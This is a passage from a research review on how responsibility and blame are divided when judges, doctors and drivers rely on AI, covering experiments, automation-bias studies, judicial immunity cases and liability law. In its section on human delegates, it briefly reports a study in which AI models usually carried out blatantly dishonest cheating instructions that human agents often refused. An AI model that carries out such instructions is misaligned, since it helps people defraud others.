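Meier and colleagues' results fit this pattern less neatly. In their first two studies, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, and this effect did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. One possible reason is that their agents acted independently, whereas one driver in each of Awad and colleagues' shared cars was supposed to correct the other. People may expect more of a human supervisor than of a mechanical one. Awad and colleagues also found no difference between humans and machines in a third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.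 The leniency therefore does not extend to every kind of car accident.

Comparing AI with a plain tool can show whether AI itself affects judgements of responsibility or whether any device would have the same effect. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports two experiments with a driver-assistance system that speaks or vibrates the steering wheel. In the first, all 746 participants read about a system that used AI. Those who read about a crash rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the AI had been active than if it had been inactive, and rated the AI's 47 points higher. In the second, 194 people read about crashes with the same kind of system, but without any mention of AI. They rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower if the system had been active, and the system's 14 points lower.

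*Intelligence brings responsibility* concludes that people share responsibility with AI but not with a mechanical tool. The evidence for this difference is strong in ratings of the assistant, which rose in one experiment and fell in the other, but much weaker in ratings of the driver. The statistical model found no reliable effect of the plain tool on the driver's rating, yet the likely range for the raw 17-point drop (about 6 to 29 points) excludes zero. Judging by the published ranges, the difference between this drop and the drop with AI could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 26 points. An ordinary warning system may therefore lower a driver's rating nearly as much as AI does. The same could be true of a printed sentencing table for a judge, but none of the court experiments included one.

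### Disagreements that remain

The choice of scale and comparison can't explain every conflict. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) used the same story and scale in several countries. In the story, Robin publishes a blog post after only skimming it, and the post turns out to be full of harmful disinformation. Robin either wrote the post without AI or generated it with a language model, which in one version was trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's blame from 0 to 100.

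British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using a language model. American participants blamed Robin 3 to 5 points more, and Chinese participants' ratings ranged from 3 points less to 2 points more. These smaller differences could be due to chance. Earp and colleagues did not predict these results and cannot say what caused them. The British participants may have seen using AI as a second fault on top of the careless skimming. But the samples also differed, since the researchers excluded about 30% of recruits in Britain and only about 10% in China, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

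For courts, the most important conflict still unexplained is between Liu and Li's experiment and those by Ozer and colleagues. Both teams used separate ratings and compared a human who receives an AI recommendation with one who assesses the case without one, but only Liu and Li found that the recommendation lowered the human's rating.

The Path Model may explain the difference. Ozer and colleagues told participants about a judge, and many thought that her office required her to decide for herself. If relying on an algorithm seemed to breach that obligation, the breach could have offset any reduction in blame from her having less control. Liu and Li's reviewer may have seemed to have a weaker personal duty. However, neither team measured obligation separately from responsibility, and their participants and stories differed in many other ways.

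Researchers could test this by describing the same AI recommendation and the same bad outcome, but calling the human either a judge or an administrative reviewer. The descriptions would need to give both the same file, time and power to reject the advice, and participants would need to be asked separately what the person should have done and could have done. If the recommendation lowered the reviewer's blame but not the judge's, obligation would be a good explanation. If it lowered both, the difference between the original studies would more likely come from their samples or another detail of their stories.

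## Do people who use the AI feel responsible, and does that make them check it?

How responsible a judge or doctor feels for an AI-assisted decision she signs may matter more to the defendant or patient than how responsible strangers think she is, because it could affect whether she checks the software. In experiments, people tend to feel less responsible when they hand a decision to AI or have no real choice. But studies have not shown that telling doctors they are fully responsible makes them more accurate. Giving them evidence they can check quickly seems more promising.

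### Handing over a moral decision

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether people would rather delegate a moral decision to AI or to another person. Participants had a choice of two donations. If they did nothing, they would give $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and if they stepped in, they would instead give $7 for vitamin A for seven children. They could also delegate the choice, but would then never learn the result. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI system they knew almost nothing about.

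The first study had about 800 participants, mostly students, and the second had more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States. In the first study, and in half of the second, the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten.

| Participants | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second study, all | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
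| Second study, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants kept the decision, but those who gave it up were more willing to give it to AI. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines making moral decisions, but unlike Hüholt and Szech's, they were judging decisions they did not have to make themselves.

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to AI and less willing to delegate to a person. When the donation was hypothetical, delegation to AI fell from 29.7% to 25.9%, a relative drop of about 13%. The paper describes delegation to AI as 40% less likely in that case, but that figure compares the trend for AI with the opposite trend for human delegates. Describing the choice as destroying a donation instead of giving one made no reliable difference, so higher stakes do not always increase delegation.

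Whether people delegated to escape responsibility is less clear. In the first study, 44% of those who chose AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting AI because it gives them a respectable reason to avoid the choice. As support, they report that participants who could delegate to AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases.

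That difference is small, and ordinary trust could explain much of the preference for AI, because an AI system might know more about charities than the participant does and a random stranger probably doesn't. Participants who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they delegated to AI. But participants offered an AI delegate felt slightly more responsible to begin with, so by the published estimates, those who delegated to AI ended up only about 0.08 points below those who delegated to a person, on a 5-point scale. People who already felt less responsible may also have been more likely to delegate.

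Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants a selfish reason to delegate. Each had $10 to divide with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave the recipient significantly less money. A control group could use a plain computer program that followed the same steps, which helps separate the effect of AI from the effect of using any machine as an intermediary.

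Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who usually cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which is the opposite of what we would expect if selfish people were simply keener to use it. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. These findings are better evidence of a wish to shed responsibility than the KIT result, although a judge seldom gains money by following a risk score.

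A human delegate can also refuse instructions. *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with the researcher Zoe Rahwan and a colleague, describes a study in which people cheated for money far more when they could delegate the task to AI. Human agents fully followed blatantly dishonest instructions only about 25% to 40% of the time, whereas AI models usually followed them. A court that replaces a law clerk with software may therefore lose someone who would have objected.

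### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

People would have another reason to delegate if others punished them less for it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's pay would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

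After a bad result, strangers gave an average of 12.96 units to choosers who had relied on the algorithm and 8.53 to those who had relied on themselves. When the delegate was a human, the averages were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average payment was positive in every case, so "less punishment" here meant a larger bonus.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment. But they report no direct test of whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. Judging by their published figures, the difference was about 3.5 units, which could be due to chance (*p* is roughly 0.2). Participants were also not reliably more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56.2% of the time) than to a person (46.1%). Those who thought they had made more errors were more likely to delegate.

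Other experiments give little sign that involving an AI in a decision reduces people's responsibility more than involving another person does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), when someone had followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found that people who shared a decision about money with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as those who shared it with another person.

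### When only one action remains

A person can also end up with less responsibility without asking for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched videos of ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather. The video then stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. One group could choose from six actions. For the others, an AI system greyed out unsafe actions and left four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

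People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ measurably between people with two actions and those with six.

The group with one action could still reject it, but that could not save the drone, and participants rarely did. A reviewer who can only confirm a report or leave it unsigned is in a similar position. If she had a second workable option, such as ordering another scan, she might feel as responsible as someone with full discretion. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could abuse this by offering a choice that only looks real.

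Participants with only one action felt less responsible but made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available on the first nine drone flights. Reducing six actions to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy.

Participants with several actions to choose from may have felt more responsible partly because of their earlier mistakes. They had probably caused some crashes before the last flight by choosing badly, while participants with one action could cause a crash only by rejecting it or running out of time.

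It is also unclear whether participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt to someone else. The abstract says that their views of the AI and its developer did not change, but the results section reports that views of the AI differed between the one-action and six-action conditions, while views of the developer stayed about the same. Either way, participants with one action had good reason to feel less responsible, since they could do little to prevent the crash. Telling them to feel more responsible would only prepare them to take the blame for it, as a "moral crumple zone".

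### Telling doctors that they are responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether assigning responsibility improves doctors' work. They recruited 105 licensed doctors through a Chinese research platform and analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each of four groups. For each of ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, the doctors gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

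The control group received no statement about responsibility. The second group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and the third read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
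| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but with so few doctors, the true effect could plausibly be from 9 points worse to 10 points better. The drop with equal responsibility could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The dynamic group's gain of 12.5 points is more convincing, as the true gain is plausibly between about 4 and 21 points.

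The gain does not show that the doctors checked the AI more carefully. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt or separate cases where ChatGPT was right from cases where it was wrong. Doctors in both the dynamic and equal groups revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet one of these groups had the highest accuracy and the other the lowest. The reminders may have helped doctors tell good advice from bad, but the results can't confirm it.

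The confidence figures are also hard to interpret. Liu and Wu say they scored each diagnosis as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and measured how far the doctor's confidence was from that score. Doctors who were wrong in 28% of cases could average 0.04 on that measure only if they had almost no confidence in nearly every wrong answer and almost complete confidence in every right one. Liu and Wu may instead have averaged confidence and accuracy before comparing them, which would make a small gap much easier to get.

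A statement on a screen is a weak substitute for a possible lawsuit or an injured patient. The dynamic arrangement also does nothing when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, and it depends on the doctor forming an opinion first. A radiologist who starts from the software's finished report has no diagnosis of her own to trigger a reminder.

### Clinicians with right and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

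| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' error rate rose from about 18% to 55%, and the least experienced radiologists' rose from 20% to 80%. These rates do not apply directly to hospitals, because the researchers invented the AI system and chose how often it would err.

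The table compares good advice with bad advice but doesn't include decisions made without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include them. Correct AI support greatly improved the professionals' decisions, while wrong support made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of them chose to consult ChatGPT on the six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. Patel, a doctor who writes a newsletter on medical AI, gives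 the average scores as 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice. Being free to ignore ChatGPT was not enough to protect the doctors from the flawed advice.

Telling people how reliable the AI is may help more than making them feel responsible. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 doctors trained in using AI had access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic light showing how reliable three other AI models judged each recommendation to be. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others, although nobody had told them that they bore more responsibility. The method would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

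The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A hospital that asks for a written defence of every disagreement with the AI adds the same kind of obstacle.

Evidence from real clinics is less alarming but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted consultations with specialists. The researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the assessments, but it could also mean that many doctors ignored the chatbot.

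### Judges and risk scores

Judges seem more willing than these clinicians to disagree with a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal risk scores, including the first randomised field trial of their effect on judges. The trial tested a score called the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they did not differ significantly from judges who did not see it in how often they wrongly predicted reoffending or failed to predict it.

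Judges followed 70% of the recommendations, but this is not evidence of automation bias because they would have agreed with many of them anyway. Unlike the mammogram experiment, the trial's result doesn't give separate error rates for good and bad advice. When a defendant is jailed, researchers often cannot tell whether the recommendation was right.

Judges who disagree with the score do not always improve on it. In a study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The less successful judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict their risk. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who departed from sentencing recommendations tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. They also found that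 the recommendations had less influence over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. This is no reassurance about AI that drafts text, which they did not review. A judge can disagree with a score after reading the file, but she has no basis for rejecting an invented case in a fluent draft until she looks it up.

### When checking is easy

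Software can make that checking easier. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles court on requests by companies that buy unpaid debts. Most defendants never respond, so the court can order them to pay by default. Its lawyers have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. The court's responsibility for these orders had not been enough to prevent the errors.

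The researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its answer to quotations or tables in the filings. They trained 66 law students to review cases with or without it, and gave them ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

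The improvement did not always help the debtors. Students got the date of last payment wrong in 22% of reviews without the assistant and 12% with it. Most of those errors were rejections of valid claims, so avoiding them helped the company. The published rates imply that the assistant cut these rejections from about 42 to 23 in 204 reviews. Debtors gained more from the check on whether the company had asked for too much money. Students caught about 17 of 18 such defects with the assistant and 11 without it.

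The students were not judges, and they had more than twice the usual time. Still, the study gives a reason to prefer software that shows its evidence over software that only gives a score. Even a judge who feels responsible cannot check a secret formula, but she can compare a payment date with the quoted line in seconds.

### What carries over, and the cost of more blame

The donation and money games are a poor model of a courtroom. Participants had no duty to the people affected, could delegate the whole decision and did not have to explain themselves, whereas a judge has to give reasons to a particular defendant. The two settings are most likely to be alike when the decision is hard. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, 41% of participants who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. Albright's finding that lenient recommendations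 influence Kentucky judges in borderline cases fits this pattern, although it doesn't show how responsible those judges felt.

The drone task is closer to the work of a radiologist with a quota of reports, because both allow little time and few useful ways to intervene. A radiologist has professional training and a patient, so she may still feel responsible when an online participant would not, but feeling responsible doesn't give her more time to find a tumour.

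Blaming doctors more for errors could also make care worse. Doctors practise defensively when they choose what will be easiest to justify later over what is best for the patient. With AI, that could mean accepting every alert, as Baird fears radiologists will, or refusing to use the software. Liu and Wu warn that concentrating liability on doctors may encourage defensive decisions, but their experiment did not test this.

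People already reject a lot of AI advice without any threat of blame. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment on military identification, participants rejected AI advice at a rate of about 45%. They switched to a wrong answer because of it at a rate of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among military cadets. Refusing useful software can also lead to errors. The Los Angeles court reviews up to 30,000 debt requests a year. If its staff made errors at the same rates as the law students, they would make about 3,000 more wrong findings a year without the assistant on the date of last payment alone.

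What a hospital or court punishes therefore matters as much as how severely it punishes. If a hospital disciplines a radiologist for signing a report without opening the scan, she has a reason to look. If it disciplines her for wrongly overruling the software but never for wrongly agreeing with it, agreeing is safest for her career.

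## Whom does the law hold liable, and how would lay judgements enter a verdict?

In the United States, a patient can sue a radiologist who carelessly misses a tumour, but a defendant can almost never sue the judge who wrongly jailed him, even if the judge left the whole decision to AI. Both errors can ruin a life, but American law shields judges from such suits to protect their independence. As a result, ordinary people's views on blame matter much more in medical cases, which can go before a jury, than in complaints about judges.

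### Judicial immunity

American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings. Immunity lets them decide cases without fearing a lawsuit from whoever loses. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that the losing side must instead appeal or ask a higher court for a writ, an order that corrects the lower court. Immunity applies even if the judge made a mistake, acted maliciously or exceeded her authority. It does not apply if the act was not judicial, or if the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

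The best-known example is *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). An Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or appointing a lawyer for the girl, who thought she was having her appendix removed. She later found out and sued, but the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, despite the very high moral stakes of his decision.

*Phillips v. Parlade* (2026) raised the question of whether using AI changes a judge's liability. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his family case. She had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. According to Yona, Phillips said that the motions had the heading, but not in capital letters, and that this proved software had read them and no human had checked the result. He argued that a judge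 who delegates her whole decision to AI performs no judicial act and acts without jurisdiction.

Federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice on 12 August 2026, so Phillips cannot file it again. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, quotes the four factors she considered: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Ruling on a motion is a normal judicial function, the motions belonged to a case before Parlade, and Phillips did not claim that anything happened outside Parlade's chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

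Phillips's argument resembles Susienka's view that a judge must make a decision her own. But immunity depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how much thought went into it, and with good reason. If immunity ended whenever a judge had not really thought about a case, every losing litigant could allege this, and judges would have to testify about their own reasoning. However, the rule also denies damages to a person whose judge really did sign an AI ruling unread.

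Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation of AI use, and a strict or hurried human could also have rejected the heading. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts at least ten federal cases that Phillips has brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* stresses that Navarro also did not decide whether judges may delegate rulings to AI. Her decision does not bind other courts, but they are likely to agree because she applied a settled test. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, had cited the same kind of factors the previous October in upholding the dismissal of a suit unrelated to AI.

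### What a defendant can do instead

According to Tom's Hardware, the law professor Eugene Volokh says litigants such as Phillips can appeal, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint.

An appeal can overturn the ruling, but an appeals court normally asks whether the ruling was lawful, not whether a person or a program wrote it. A defendant whose AI-written sentence falls within the legal range may therefore have little to appeal, and he may stay in jail until the appeal is over. Sometimes an appeal is unnecessary because the judge withdraws a faulty ruling, as both judges in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) did.

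An appeals court can also send the case to a different judge, as the Fifth Circuit did after Judge Wingate's errors. It can criticise a judge publicly on much weaker evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes an opinion in a Texas election case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in some of his work. The appeals judges were not certain that he had used it in that case, but they repeated Senator Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgement.

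Discipline punishes the judge or deters other judges, but it does not compensate the defendant. Browning (2025) writes in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"* that ultimate responsibility will always remain with the human judge. In American law, this is true if responsibility means having to answer for the decision, but largely untrue if it means legal liability.

### What *Loomis* requires of judges who use risk scores

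*State v. Loomis* gives defendants a right to reasons for their sentences. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk score.

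The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) held that this did not violate his right to due process (fair legal procedure). The later part of the opinion, available on FindLaw, sets out how judges may use the scores:

- A judge may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision.
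- A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe.
- A judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the developer keeps the weighting secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that it needs constant monitoring and updating.

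These rules are easier to satisfy than they look. The trial judge had cited the score as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, which is very close to using it to decide whether to imprison the defendant. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given other reasons, and he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody, including the judge, can check whether that is true. A defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must also prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is hard when the judge has listed several proper ones.

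The court thought that Loomis had a fair chance to challenge the score because he could correct the report's 21 answers about his criminal history. That would help a defendant whose report included someone else's convictions, but not one whose score gave too much weight to accurate facts.

### What a patient has to prove

Doctors have no comparable immunity, but a patient who sues one for negligence must prove a lack of reasonable care, not just a bad result.

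In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains how English courts judge reasonable care. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints to control his convulsions. The hospital was not negligent, because doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions and a responsible body of medical opinion accepted its practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after a doctor did not insert a breathing tube. The court added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis, but the doctor was not negligent either.

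Moral stakes affect this standard. Berz lists four considerations behind it: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how burdensome the precautions are, and how useful the activity is to society. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as an inequality in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance that it prevents a harm, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a second look at a scan costs $20 and catches one missed problem in every 1,000 scans. If the problem is a cancer and missing it does $500,000 of harm, the second look is worth $500. If it is a broken finger and the harm is $5,000, the second look is worth $5. Berz cautions that English courts treat the four considerations as a framework for judgement, not a formula, and for doctors they leave most of the weighing to the profession.

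Negligence law therefore separates the stakes known in advance from the harm that follows, while most blame experiments combine them. The known stakes help determine whether the doctor was careless, and the harm determines whether there is a claim and how much it is worth. A radiologist who rushes a cancer scan is careless, but she owes nothing if the patient turns out to be healthy.

### Following or rejecting the software

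Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines for some diagnoses once the machines were demonstrably better than doctors. Berz disagrees, arguing that a tool's average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to use it, because the legal standard is what a human doctor could reasonably understand and act on. In her view, a duty arises only when an institution has approved the tool and the doctor has enough information about the tool and its individual outputs to make a judgement. Without that information, the doctor could not know whether a tool that is better on average is systematically worse for a minority of patients.

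Berz's condition is sensible, but it may not protect doctors for long. English courts have already faulted doctors under *Bolitho* for not using available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm. They also treat clinical guidelines as strong evidence and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. Once a national guideline recommends an AI mammogram reader, a radiologist who ignores it will need a good reason.

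The radiologist in the earlier example dismissed a correctly marked tumour as an old scar. In England, the patient would have to show that no responsible body of radiologists would have done the same, or that their reasons for doing so would have been illogical. She would also have to show that earlier treatment would probably have made a difference. The table gives the likely position of each party in this and two other situations.

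| What happened | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows wrong advice | Liable if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the error | Pays for its employee's negligence, and may be at fault for choosing or monitoring the tool badly | May be liable if the software was defective |
| Doctor rejects correct advice | Liable if no reasonable doctor would have rejected it | Pays for its employee's negligence | Usually not liable, since the software worked |
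| Software reports alone | Usually not liable for a case she never saw | Liable if it adopted or monitored the tool carelessly | May be liable if the software was defective |

In practice, American claims fall mostly on doctors. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI, and that hospitals sometimes share the liability. Brian Sheppard, one of the researchers behind the brain bleed experiments, says software companies usually face little liability and will probably be able to protect themselves further.

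Lawyers disagree about whether a hospital should be liable for its software as it is for its staff. Berz points out that AI systems are products that distant companies design and control, not employees. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the opposite argument: if a company must pay for an employee's mistakes but not for an AI's, it has a reason to replace the employee with AI and then blame the AI's "autonomy". Their argument is stronger where the software reports alone, because there may be no negligent doctor whose mistakes the hospital must pay for.

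The patient has to prove the case but usually cannot see what the software did. Berz argues that existing English law lets a court draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. If a hospital deletes the software's output, the court could therefore assume that the output would have helped the patient.

Patients can also sue when nobody told them about a risk. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after a hospital removed a benign growth. The operation involved no malpractice, but a Chinese court found the hospital at fault because it had not warned of that particular complication. Zhang fears that doctors who use AI will protect themselves by disclosing everything, which would make patients more anxious and reduce consent to a formality.

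### Rules on oversight and on sharing fault

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and reject it or stop the system. Article 26 requires the institutions that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover three of the four things a reviewer needs before blame is fair: information, competence and the authority to reject the output. The fourth is time, which neither article expressly guarantees, although Article 26 also mentions "necessary support".

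An amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) also call for human oversight, but they are only advisory.

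The AI Act does not give an injured patient a claim for damages, and the EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. A European patient must therefore rely on national negligence law or the EU's new product liability rules. According to Nguyen and colleagues, those rules apply to products released from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and make its producer strictly liable. No American state has enacted an equivalent for AI.

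Colorado has adopted a narrower rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nguyen and colleagues report that it applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It divides fault between the developer and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) according to how far each was to blame. The algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness could raise the question of how to divide fault, because both its developers and the health systems that bought it contributed to its racial bias. But the rule would not cover a tumour that software missed for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

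### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Lay judgement enters a verdict most directly through an American jury. Jurors decide whether each party was at fault and, in many states, what percentage of the fault each bears. The judge then uses those percentages to calculate who pays what. In England, judges decide negligence claims without a jury, so public opinion has much less influence.

An AI system cannot appear on the verdict form because it is not a legal person. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how jurors reassign the blame they would have given to an AI. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for fault and gave each of them two of four cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the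 AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

In the main analysis, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases, as did 97 of the 389 individual judgements (about 25%). Three participants gave identical first answers for the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers, given when the AI was no longer an option, differed. The last two columns show what the victim would collect for a $100,000 loss if the user had no money, under two legal rules explained below.

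| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Separate shares | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes all of the AI's fault | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. Under the stricter standard, the company should take all of the AI's share, so the participants in the second and third rows both count as leaking blame. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%) by this standard. Under the looser standard, everyone's share can grow in proportion, as in the second row, and only participants who gave the victim or user more than that count as leaking blame. They did so in 26 of 95 judgements (27%),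 excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault.

The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because someone who removes the AI and scales up the remaining shares has not changed their view of anyone. American courts often divide a bankrupt defendant's share this way. The higher figure matters more to someone who thinks companies should answer fully for their AI. Neither figure is a share of all participants. Out of all 389 judgements, leakage occurred in about 18% by the stricter standard and 7% by the other. Some of this leakage may be noise, because people often revise their answers when asked twice, and nobody answered a second time with the AI still on the list.

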